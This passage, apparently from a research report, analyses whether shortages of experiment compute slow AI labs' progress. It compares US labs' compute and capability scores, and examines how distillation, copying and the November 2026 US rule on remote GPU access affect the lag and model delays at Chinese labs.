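Comparing changes supports the claim better, because it removes fixed differences between labs. During 2025, compute grew about 5.7-fold at Anthropic, 4.5-fold at OpenAI, 3.8-fold at DeepMind and 3.1-fold at xAI. Between the two models in the table, scores rose in the same order, by about 1.8 points a month at Anthropic, 1.5 at OpenAI, 0.5 at DeepMind and 0.2 at xAI. But this result depends on which models one compares. OpenAI gained only about one point a month if one starts from GPT-5 instead of GPT-5.2 Pro and ends with the standard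 GPT-5.5. Anthropic's growth is also uncertain, because Epoch AI estimated its 2024 compute from spending and its 2025 compute from a rival's memo about electrical power. Estimated from spending alone, Anthropic's compute grew 2.7-fold and OpenAI's 2.4-fold.

The five labs' compute also differs too little to show the effect of a severe shortage, such as a tenfold one. At the end of 2025 OpenAI had less than three times as much compute as xAI, and a year earlier DeepMind, which then had the most, had about twice as much. If progress depends on compute raised to the power 0.43, as the forum estimate discussed earlier implies, a lab with 2.7 times as much compute progresses only about 1.5 times as fast.

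Their budgets have changed quickly since then. OpenAI's capacity will probably more than triple in 2026, according to Epoch AI. Forlini (2026) reports in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* that Anthropic spent $5.6 billion on compute in the second quarter. That is 82% of its cloud bill for all of 2025. xAI had about 1.1 million H100 equivalents for its own use in mid-2026.

### What scores and release dates miss

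A capability score measures a released model, so it reflects the quality of a lab's research, the size of the final training run and the time the model spends reasoning. A lab with weak methods can raise its score with a bigger run. Epoch AI warns that developers can also optimize for particular benchmarks, and that a model built for one field may score low on the general scale. The scores also have wide uncertainty intervals. The interval for Claude Opus 4.5 is 146.6 to 155.9, which includes the central estimates for Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 Pro.

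Release dates are even less informative. According to Epoch AI's list of models, OpenAI released five numbered successors to GPT-5 in the 259 days after its launch. Z.ai released four successors to GLM-4.6 in a period of the same length, with a small fraction of OpenAI's compute. A lab can give a small update a new number, and a lab that follows others may find it easier to release often.

How long a lab stays ahead may be a better measure of its research. GPT-4 led the index for about a year after March 2023. The second-longest lead, held by OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, lasted a little over three months. OpenAI's compute grew roughly 17-fold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025, but the company did not regain a lead as long as GPT-4's. Its rivals were also buying chips, and they had learned from its products what was possible.

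The best measure of original research would be which lab used each important method first, but the leading labs publish too little for outsiders to tell when most methods were first used. Even when a lab publishes a method, another lab may have used it earlier.

### Anthropic, Meta and xAI

Anthropic is the usual example of a lab that did well while spending less on compute. Its cloud bill was 37% of OpenAI's in 2024 and 42% in 2025. In Epoch AI's data, its updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet set a record in October 2024 among models without special reasoning training. Claude Opus 4.5 was about four points behind Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, and by June 2026 Claude Fable 5 had almost exactly matched GPT-5.5 Pro.

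Anthropic's disadvantage to OpenAI in research compute was smaller than its disadvantage in spending. In 2025, Anthropic spent 60% of its compute budget on R&D and OpenAI spent about half of its larger budget, so Anthropic had roughly 51% as much money for R&D compute. Much of Anthropic's hardware is Amazon and Google chips, which may be cheaper. If Anthropic divided its chips as it divided its money, it had about 710,000 H100 equivalents for R&D at the end of the year, about 80% of OpenAI's 900,000.

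Even a real twofold gap in R&D compute might not show up in the scores. If research speed again scales with compute to the power of 0.43, a lab with 51% of OpenAI's R&D compute would progress about 75% as fast. OpenAI's scores rose about 12 points a year from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5. If scores followed research speed, Anthropic would fall behind by about three points a year, which is less than the uncertainty in each score. Anthropic's success is therefore compatible with the claim that experiments limit research, though it shows that a lab can offset a twofold disadvantage in compute.

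More compute did not guarantee steady progress either. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic's models went through a rough patch compared with OpenAI's in the third quarter of 2026. Anthropic's compute costs had risen by about two-thirds in the previous quarter. However, this is one commentator's judgment of how useful the models were in practice, and some of the new compute was for customers.

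Meta is a better counterexample. In late 2024 it built a cluster of 100,000 H100s for frontier models, and Epoch AI's central estimate is that Meta's AI lab had slightly more compute than Anthropic at the end of that year. In 2025 Meta used 32,000 H100s to train Llama 4 Behemoth, its largest disclosed run that year, but never released the model. Behemoth's training therefore counts as experiment compute, so one large failure can raise the share of a lab's spending that goes to experiments.

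Epoch AI estimates that Meta had between 124,000 and 480,000 H100 equivalents at the end of 2024, but most of them may not have been available to its AI lab. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) cites outside estimates that about half ran the systems that choose posts and advertisements. Meta's lab may therefore have had less compute than Anthropic. In 2025, Meta spent $15 billion to bring in the head of the data company Scale AI, hired researchers from rivals, and roughly quadrupled the lab's chips. Its Muse Spark model came close to Gemini 3.1 Pro in April 2026, but because the staff and compute changed at the same time, nobody can say how much of the recovery came from the chips.

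xAI had about half as much compute as OpenAI at the end of 2024 and used it very differently. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train and GPT-5 6.6 × 10²⁵, and marks both figures as speculative. At 30% utilization in 16-bit arithmetic, Grok 4 would have occupied all of xAI's end-2024 capacity for about 96 days. GPT-5 would have occupied OpenAI's for less than a week. Grok 4 still scored three points lower than GPT-5, which came out a month later.

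This fits the idea that experiments matter more than the size of the final run. OpenAI had more chips and far more of them free for research. But it was also older and had accumulated more research results, and the comparison would change if either training estimate were off by several-fold. By spring 2026, Grok 4.3 Beta scored below recent models from Alibaba and Z.ai, which had much less compute than xAI, though copying may have helped Alibaba and Z.ai.

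### Success buys chips, and researchers follow them

Compute and scores may be correlated partly because good results let labs buy more chips. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, on strong demand for its coding models. In May it agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for all of xAI's Colossus 1 data center and part of Colossus 2, more than twice its cloud bill for 2025. Revenue from models it had already built paid for these chips. The deal also moved compute away from xAI, which had the lowest scores in the table, so the next comparison of budgets and scores will seem to support the claim more strongly for a reason unrelated to experiments.

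Google and Meta offer a cleaner test, because advertising pays for most of their chips and a poor AI model does not immediately shrink their budgets. In the 2026 scores they came third and fourth, behind two companies that depend on AI revenue and on investors who expect it. Anthropic overtook Google despite Google's large budget, although that budget may have kept Google competitive. This test supports only limited conclusions, because it covers just two companies and their scores differ by half a point.

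Compute also attracts researchers. While recruiting in 2025, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, promised "by far the greatest compute per researcher". Noam Shazeer, one of the inventors of the transformer, moved in June 2026 from Google DeepMind to OpenAI, the two labs with the most compute, as The Information reported. If the best researchers gather at the labs with the most chips, comparing labs will overstate how much the same researchers would gain from more chips. For a lab's managers, however, easier recruitment is a real benefit of having more chips.

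Researchers can bring in compute as well. Hoodline (2026) describes people leaving Google to found companies that buy their own compute. One founder explained, "No one's going to take it away from you." Ricursive Intelligence, founded by the former Google researchers Anna Goldie and Azalia Mirhoseini, has raised about $335 million. In such cases investors pay for chips because they trust the team, and anyone later counting the company's results would credit them to both the chips and the team.

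### Disputes over research compute

Researchers at the richest labs complain of shortages too, and some of their complaints are more specific than those from China. At OpenAI, researchers have to apply to senior executives for computing "credits". The American Bazaar relays a Financial Times report, based on accounts from ten current and former employees, that people working outside language models increasingly had requests refused or received too little to validate their research. These accounts directly describe how scarce compute is said to slow research, with people unable to run the experiments needed to confirm their ideas.

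Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, rejected the suggestion that the company was neglecting basic research. *Senior staff departing OpenAI as firm prioritizes ChatGPT development* quotes him as saying that long-term research still received most of the company's compute, with hundreds of projects started by researchers themselves. OpenAI can spend most of its compute on research and still refuse a video team the amount it needs, especially after an internal "code red" in December 2025 told staff to concentrate on improving ChatGPT. The refusals show that management chose between projects, possibly because it expected less from the ones it turned down.

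The Star's *Google’s own AI researchers jockey for access to its computing* (2026) reports that some Google researchers feel they lose chips to paying users of the company's cloud. Inside DeepMind, access to compute affects which projects people choose, which leaders they align themselves with and how fast they work. Google replied that it has a rigorous process for allocating compute to its most important work. The Next Web's *Google has sold so much TPU capacity* adds that all the major developers have less compute than their research plans require. That article discusses a Bloomberg report on the same dispute, so the two articles may not be independent.

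Selling chips to outsiders also pays for more chips, so researchers who lose cluster time this year may get it back later. In the short run, though, Google's researchers have the same problem that Lin described at Alibaba.

Bryan Catanzaro, who leads applied deep learning research at Nvidia, told Fortune (2026) that even Nvidia's own researchers are short of its chips. The same article quotes Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, calling the allocation of chips "pain and suffering". Such complaints suggest that more experiments still have value at very large budgets, which supports the idea that research output still rises with compute. They can't show how much it rises, because researchers don't pay for the chips they ask for and so will want more even when the expected benefit is small.

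### Where the largest breakthroughs came from

In its April 2026 article on whether labs with less compute can keep up, Epoch AI argued that many of the most notable innovations came from the organizations with the most compute. Its examples were transformer-based language models, scaling laws, and reasoning models, all from Google or OpenAI. The author expected labs with less compute to find new methods, if anything, more slowly than their rivals.

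The article acknowledges in a footnote that the examples do not show that the discoveries needed large budgets. The transformer and OpenAI's scaling laws came largely from small experiments. Reasoning models are stronger evidence that large budgets were needed, because they rely on large-scale reinforcement learning. Epoch AI guesses that o1 took about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, assuming that most of the compute went into an existing base model. DeepSeek-R1, which followed within months, took about a tenth as much. A follower can skip the failed attempts, so R1's figure doesn't show how much compute OpenAI needed to find the method.

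According to the footnote, who made the discoveries is still informative. A large budget could help even if the successful experiment was small, since it lets a lab try many ideas and quickly scale up the one that works. But rich labs also employ a large share of the best researchers. If they employed half, and compute made no difference, there would still be a one in eight chance that all three breakthroughs came from them. Three examples chosen after the fact can't rule out that explanation. Scale may also determine what counts as a breakthrough, because an idea becomes famous when someone trains a large and useful model with it.

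Reverse causation, in which successful research brings in compute, is less of a problem for the earliest example, the transformer. Google was rich from search advertising long before 2017, so the transformer's success did not fund the chips used to invent it. The problem is greater for OpenAI, which gained most of its present compute after ChatGPT succeeded. Its 2019 model GPT-2 took less than a thousandth as much compute as DeepSeek-V3's pre-training. OpenAI may have been well funded for its time when it studied scaling laws, but its computing capacity in 2026 is weak evidence of how much it needed then.

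DeepSeek's record is the main evidence on the other side. Besides multi-head latent attention, described earlier, DeepSeek developed group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which simplifies reinforcement learning. The usual method before it, which OpenAI had developed, trains a second model, often as large as the first, to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO has the model write several answers to the same question and compares them with one another:

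advantage of an answer = (its reward − the group's average reward) / the group's standard deviation

If one of four answers is correct and earns a reward of 1, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The correct answer gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6, so training makes the correct one more likely. The lab no longer has to train or store the second model.

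Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) credits latent attention, a better mixture-of-experts design and multi-token prediction with letting DeepSeek-V3 overtake Meta's Llama 3 among open models while using a tenth of the compute. Meta did not have better methods than DeepSeek, even though its lab had about 250,000 H100 equivalents when DeepSeek probably had tens of thousands of chips at most.

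Both of DeepSeek's methods make an existing approach more efficient, while the transformer and reasoning models introduced new ones. This pattern is consistent with the idea that scarcity directs research toward saving compute, and also with Epoch AI's view that the largest advances come from rich labs. But classifying advances this way is partly a matter of judgment, and outsiders' counts depend on what labs publish. DeepSeek published GRPO, whereas OpenAI kept the details of o1's training secret, so outsiders would still credit DeepSeek if OpenAI had found a similar method first.

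## Copying, distillation and the delays at Chinese labs in late 2026

Chinese labs have at most a tenth of the leading US labs' compute, yet their best models are only months behind. If a shortage of experiments slows research badly, the lag ought to be longer. Chinese labs may be getting some results without running the experiments themselves, by learning from labs that did. In autumn 2026, both their chip supply and their access to US models' outputs came under pressure, which offers an imperfect test of how much they had depended on each.

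### How far behind Chinese models are

Every model at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index since 2023 has come from the United States. Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months over that period, with a range of 4 to 14 months. The best guide to 2026 is the gap between open-weight models, which anyone can download, and closed ones. Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models, many of them Chinese, have lagged by an average of four months since January. Chris McGuire, interviewed in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, said that Moonshot's Kimi K3 was probably both the most capable Chinese model and the best open-weight one.

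The same data can give a longer lag. The four-month lag corresponds to an average gap of 8 index points, but Epoch AI estimates that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, 8 points would take almost seven months. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous writer scaling01 explains why such figures differ. Labs release models at intervals, so a Chinese model rarely has exactly the same score as an earlier US one. If US models scored 150 in January and 156 in July, and a Chinese model scored 153 in October, the lag would be nine months measured from the January model and three months from the July one. A trend line through the US scores would give six months, and scaling01 prefers that method.

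| Comparison | Date | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese and US models, Epoch index | Since 2023 | 7 months on average |
| Open-weight and closed models, Epoch index | Since January 2026 | 4 months, or 8 points |
| Kimi K3 and leading US models, cyberattack tests | July 2026 | 32.2% against 76.2% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro and an earlier US model | December 2026 | 93 days |

The 93-day figure comes from EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). Matching one US model is easier than matching the best one, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was still 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models on a separate index, according to the same article. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index put the top US and Chinese models only 2.7% apart, according to Caixin Global (2026). Converting a percentage difference in scores into months requires knowing how quickly the scores rise.

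Gaps can be much wider on particular skills. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes tests by British and American government institutes, including one in which a model must turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Shen (2026) reported in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that Kimi K3's overall score was less than half the average of the leading US models. A lab that copies other models or tunes its own for popular benchmarks would look closer to the frontier on those benchmarks than on less familiar tests.

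### How long a lag to expect

A lag of several months is less surprising than it sounds, because the frontier moves so fast. By the growth rates that Cunningham and colleagues cite, compute in large training runs rises four- to fivefold a year, and better methods make each unit of it about three times as useful. Effective compute, which combines the two, therefore rises 12- to 15-fold a year. For a lab with the same methods as the leaders but a tenth of their training compute,

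lag = ln(10) / ln(12) = 0.93 years

or 11 months at the slower rate. At the faster rate it is 10 months.

The lab would have the same methods only if it copied them or found them itself. In the economic models described earlier, a tenfold shortage of experiment compute cuts research effort by a factor of 2.2 to 10. If the lab copied nothing, its methods would eventually be worse by about the same factor. Its total disadvantage in effective compute would then be 22- to 100-fold, which means a lag of 14 to 22 months.

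Chinese labs have done better than both estimates. By the same formula, a seven-month lag corresponds to a four- to fivefold gap in effective compute, and a four-month lag to a gap of about 2.4-fold. A lab with a tenth of the chips must therefore have matched the leaders' methods and made up a further factor of two to four. These figures are rough because index scores depend on more than effective compute.

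Part of the explanation may be that Chinese labs have more chips than outsiders think. In the SemiAnalysis article *No Red Flags*, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) estimate that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts reached China. If each needed 1.5 kilowatts with cooling, that would be a million chips. They cite trade statistics in which the value of servers China records arriving from Taiwan is 75 times the value Taiwan reports sending there. Some of these are ordinary servers that arrived legally through other countries, but average prices of $350,000 to $450,000 for shipments through Malaysia and Indonesia suggest AI hardware. Hidden chips are a poor explanation for MiniMax and Z.ai, though, because their published accounts include fees for rented compute.

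### Learning from other labs

Copying a published method is the simplest way to skip experiments, but researchers can sometimes reproduce a method before a paper describes it. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, impressed biologists before DeepMind had published its design. Within seven months, a small academic team that knew only a few high-level details had built a similar system, RoseTTAFold. Epoch AI puts RoseTTAFold's score on one accuracy measure at 80.3%, against 90.2% for AlphaFold 2, and estimates that it used about half as much training compute. Reasoning models spread in a similar way after OpenAI announced o1. An Epoch AI writer had heard by word of mouth that Anthropic reproduced the approach in about two weeks.

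Copying takes time even when the method is clear. If a new training run lasts three months, a lab that starts on the day a rival releases its model will be at least three months behind. A four-month lag leaves one month to work out what the rival did. So labs that stay four months behind are probably developing many of the same methods in parallel, or adding copied skills in post-training, which takes less time than a full run.

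A lab that hires a researcher from a leading lab can avoid repeating failed experiments that papers don't mention, because the researcher knows which ideas failed there. Yao Shunyu, for example, moved from OpenAI to Tencent. But researchers also move toward labs with more compute, and most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay. Epoch AI guesses that higher pay is part of the reason.

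Epoch AI doubts that copying closes much of the gap, mainly because knowledge flows both ways. Chinese labs publish their methods and release their weights, so OpenAI or Google can adopt anything useful and apply it with ten times the compute. Economists have found large spillovers between companies, but not large enough to offset a tenfold difference in compute. In one study Epoch AI cites, a 10% rise in R&D at companies working on similar technology raised a firm's market value by 2% to 3%. MiniMax and Z.ai still spend far more on experiments than on final training runs, which they wouldn't need to do if they could simply copy.

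Copying probably keeps Chinese labs' methods near the frontier. A lab that is behind has more to learn from the leader than the leader has to learn from it, so an equal exchange of papers and people can help the lab behind more. The exchange isn't equal, though, because the leading US labs keep most of their methods secret. It is harder to see how copying could put Chinese labs' methods ahead, and a lab with a tenth of the training compute would need better methods than the leaders to catch up with them.

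### What distillation can replace

Distillation lets a lab benefit from a leading lab's unpublished work. A strong model's answers reflect the data its developer collected and the post-training experiments the developer ran. A lab that trains on enough of these answers can acquire some of the model's skill without learning how the developer produced it.

DeepSeek's own experiments show how much a model can learn from another model's answers. The company trained smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen family on about 800,000 answers from DeepSeek-R1, about 4 billion tokens in total.

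| Model | Active parameters | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen student | 32 billion | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen student | 7 billion | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest student model kept most of its teacher's score on MATH, a set of competition problems, but less than half of it on GPQA, which tests advanced science. Epoch AI estimates that distillation cut the pre-training compute needed for a given score by a factor of a hundred or more on MATH, but only several-fold on GPQA. If evaluators tested a lab's models mainly on mathematics, the lab could therefore appear to have closed a tenfold compute gap.

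The evidence is thinner for broad ability. Olmo 3, an open model, beat the best open models of its size with a sixth as many training tokens, but distillation was only one part of its training method. OpenAI's small "mini" models, probably distilled from larger ones, do almost as well as the originals in many uses but worse on tests of factual recall. Epoch AI bases its guess that distillation narrows a tenfold gap severalfold on such cases. That roughly matches the factor of two to four left unexplained above, but both estimates are rough, so the match is weak support for either.

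The amounts of data that US labs report are large by this standard. In September 2026 Anthropic tied more than 23 million exchanges with its Claude models to Moonshot, according to *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026). If each had 10,000 tokens, the length that Epoch AI assumes for similar exchanges by MiniMax, Moonshot would have collected 230 billion tokens, more than 50 times as many as DeepSeek used for the Qwen students. Moonshot could have generated the same amount of text with Kimi K3, though not answers better than Kimi K3's own. This would have taken about 2.3 × 10²² FLOP, at two FLOP per active parameter per token, which is less than half of what Moonshot used for its main test of Attention Residuals.

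Distillation can replace some experiments on training data and on how a model should respond, but it doesn't show which optimizer to use or whether a large run will stay stable. It also can't produce a skill that no existing model has. Epoch AI expects labs to need their own large-scale reinforcement learning as well, since a model learns partly from its own mistakes. Distillation also depends on access to the leading labs' models, and those labs can block suspicious users or keep their best models private.

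### Whether scarcity makes labs more efficient

Another explanation for the short lag is that scarcity has made Chinese labs better at research. A method that halves the compute for a training run may be the only way a small lab can train a model, while a rich lab would just finish sooner, so the small lab looks harder for such methods. It also risks less if an attempt fails, and it builds up habits and software that save compute on later runs. DeepSeek's latent attention and Moonshot's claimed 2.5-fold gain in training efficiency for Kimi K3 are the kind of results to expect if this explanation is right. More recently, Z.ai released GLM-5.4 in late November 2026. Z.ai says a new design lets this 750-billion-parameter model perform as well as models with 2 to 3 trillion, as reported in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

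Rich labs also have a strong incentive to save compute. A 10% saving on OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024 would have been worth about $500 million, more than MiniMax and Z.ai together spent on R&D compute in the periods covered by their accounts. OpenAI can also run more tests to find the saving. If scarcity alone led to efficiency, university groups, which have had fewer chips than any of these companies, should have kept up. DeepSeek and Moonshot had talented staff and enough chips for serious experiments, so they may have succeeded despite scarcity.

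The argument also requires a very large lead in methods. If methods improve threefold a year, a lab with a tenth of its rivals' compute has to be 25 months ahead of them in methods to match their models, and has to stay that far ahead while publishing its discoveries. Nothing in the record suggests that any Chinese lab has such a lead. A shortage of compute more plausibly affects which methods labs look for, as DeepSeek's focus on efficiency suggests.

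### The November 2026 rule

Until late 2026, a Chinese lab could use Nvidia chips that it wasn't allowed to import by renting them in another country. In November, BIS issued a rule meant to stop this, which took effect on the 19th. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a supplier needs a license if it knows that its chips will go to a data center that provides "significant" compute to companies based in China or certain other countries. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operand. An H100 does about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so it counts for 15,832 units, and the threshold is about 758 H100s. KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026) puts it at roughly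 750 H100s or 330 of Nvidia's newer B200s.

A cluster of that size is small for a final training run but useful for experiments. At 30% utilization, 758 H100s could repeat all the published tests of Moonshot's three methods, described earlier, in less than three weeks, and the experiments behind Barnett's 36 innovations in eleven weeks. Training a model with 50 billion active parameters on 30 trillion tokens would take the same cluster about 15 months.

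The threshold applies to all of a data center's Chinese customers combined, and data centers that share work over a network count as one. Experiments are separate jobs, so a lab could spread them over several unconnected sites, each below the threshold. It can't easily do that with a final training run, because the chips have to exchange data constantly. Taken literally, the rule restricts large training runs much more than experiments.

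The rule's practical effects may be broader. It also requires licenses for shipping advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies. Nanos and colleagues cite a report that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop sending AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, and write that data centers with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their chips. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) puts the cloud business delayed or canceled since the rule at $12.58 billion. A supplier that avoided Chinese customers altogether would refuse them small rentals as well as large ones.

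Data centers that were already serving Chinese companies have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license or cut off access. A rule that was only a few days old can't have delayed a model that was late in November, unless suppliers had pulled out in advance.

### What held up the models

On November 26, Reuters reported on Z.ai and Moonshot, citing people familiar with the companies. Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, that month but had not done so. It hoped to finish training by the end of the year, but the new rule could delay the launch until early 2027 or later. Moonshot usually leaves about six months between major models, but it expected the gap to grow to a year or more if it lost all its overseas compute. That would put Kimi K4 in about mid-2027. Tencent had announced its own delay on November 18.

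| Report | Cause given | What the report says about experiments |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.5 missed its November date | Partly defenses against distillation | Nothing |
| GLM-5.5 may slip into 2027 | Limits on overseas compute | Nothing; training was unfinished |
| Kimi K4 may slip to mid-2027 | Complete loss of overseas compute | Nothing separate from training |
| Tencent's next model may take longer | Limits on rented and owned compute | Only that training will suffer |
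| DeepSeek restricted its users | Too little compute | Nothing |

The best-supported explanation for the delays so far is that distillation became harder. One of Reuters' sources said that US labs' better defenses against it had partly caused the delay to Z.ai's GLM-5.5, and another said that they had slowed Moonshot's work. Moonshot had begun using Google's and Meta's models instead of OpenAI's and Anthropic's, as Constantin also recounts. Comparing the two labs also supports this explanation. Moonshot trains its models on rented chips abroad, while Z.ai has partly opened its own data center with Chinese chips. If problems with overseas compute had caused the delays so far, Moonshot should have been late first. But Z.ai missed its date first, and Moonshot's Kimi K4 wasn't due until about January 2027, six months after Kimi K3.

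This evidence bears indirectly on experiments. If a lab can no longer copy a rival's answers, it has to make and test its own training data, which takes staff time and experiment compute. A lab with plenty of chips could replace the lost data faster. The delay to GLM-5.5 may therefore show a shortage of experiment compute that distillation had hidden. It may also show that good data takes time to make however many chips a lab has, as Liang told DeepSeek's investors in May.

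A shortage of capacity for final runs would also explain much of what Reuters reported. GLM-5.5 has four times as many parameters as GLM-5.4. If the share of active parameters is the same, training it takes four times as much compute on the same data and 16 times as much on four times the data. In July, months before the rule, *Moonshot AI reportedly eyes more Nvidia Blackwell chips for Kimi K4* (Chen, 2026) reported that Moonshot wanted Kimi K4 to be much larger than Kimi K3 and was looking for more chips to train it. Z.ai, meanwhile, released GLM-5.4 with a new design while its larger model was late. This suggests it was shorter of capacity for large runs than for experiments, though the design may have been ready for some time.

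Moonshot's forecast doesn't show how strongly research depends on chips, because the company hasn't disclosed what share of its compute it rents abroad. Suppose losing that compute would double the time between models. If development time is inversely proportional to compute, as it would be for a final run of fixed size, the overseas share must be half. If progress depends on compute raised to the power 0.43, as in the forum estimate discussed earlier, the share must be about four-fifths. According to KIberblick, The Information reported that overseas Nvidia chips were crucial to the development of Kimi K3, but "development" could mean experiments, the final run or both.

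Moonshot may also have some Nvidia chips in China. Stan (2026), in *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China*, relays a Bloomberg report on a contract for 32 servers with banned chips, though Moonshot disputes the documents. At the usual eight chips per server, the contract would cover 256 chips, which is enough for a steady program of experiments but far too few for the final training run of a flagship model.

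Tencent had complained of a shortage before the rule existed. In August, Tang Daosheng, who heads its cloud business, wrote in a company magazine that a serious lack of compute had slowed both model training and products (郑, 2026, *腾讯高管回应“腾讯做AI慢了”质疑*). Tang was answering criticism that Tencent had been slow in AI, and so had a reason to blame chips. On November 18, Tencent's president, Liu Chiping, told investors that the company's next Hunyuan model might take longer because both rented and self-built compute were limited, and that computing efficiency was improving quickly each year (钛媒体 [TMTPost], 2026, *腾讯：可能需要更长时间才能推出下一个版本模型*).

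Tencent had been releasing a major version of Hunyuan about every two months, according to 凤凰网's *腾讯：受芯片限制，下一代模型训练需更长时间* (2026), so even a modest delay would be noticeable. But the next version is also meant to be much bigger. Yicai Global's *Tencent’s Hunyuan AI Aims to Develop Bigger Next-Gen Models* reports that the team sees plenty of room to improve post-training and is investing heavily in large-scale reinforcement learning. Such experiments take a lot of compute, so Tencent's delay could involve experiments it couldn't run, though nobody at the company has said so.

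Inference competed with research for chips. On November 5, Tencent said it had expanded inference capacity for its Hy4 model tenfold after heavy demand from users of its WorkBuddy assistant, according to TechNode's *Tencent expands Hy4 inference capacity tenfold as WorkBuddy demand surges* (2026). Ten days later, DeepSeek began limiting its free chatbot, telling users that it lacked the compute to read more than the first 20 pages or 10,000 tokens of a long file. The limits suggest that DeepSeek was keeping some chips for research, but it didn't say how it divided them. In *分析｜算力掣肘下 国产AI实验室如何保增长* (2026), Caixin (财新网) links such limits to a general slowdown in new models and says that several labs were turning to applications for growth. Moonshot's search for capacity in Europe was also mainly for inference, although it asked about training clusters too, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese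 AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers*.

Money limited some labs more than others. TMTPost's report of December 1 quotes an industry source who said that Z.ai and Moonshot could not yet afford to build their own clusters of 10,000 chips, whereas DeepSeek had High-Flyer's backing. Even Tencent was closing loss-making businesses to free up money for chips. A license to rent chips abroad would help a lab in Z.ai's position only if it could afford the rent. The rental price of Nvidia's B300 fell by 7% from the end of October, to $7.19 an hour, while Asian data centers looked for American customers to replace Chinese ones. If those customers are AI labs, the rule gives Chinese labs less compute and their rivals more.

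None of these reports describes a canceled experiment or a method that a lab could not test. The rule's full effect will come later, since existing rentals can continue until February. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on December 2, estimates that strict enforcement against remote access and smuggling, together with an end to licensed sales of Nvidia's H200, would widen the gap between US and Chinese compute in 2027 from sixfold to twelvefold. By the formula used above, that doubling would add about three months to the lag if Chinese labs kept up with the leaders' methods. A much longer lag would suggest that they had also fallen behind in methods, because they had lost experiments, distillation data or both.
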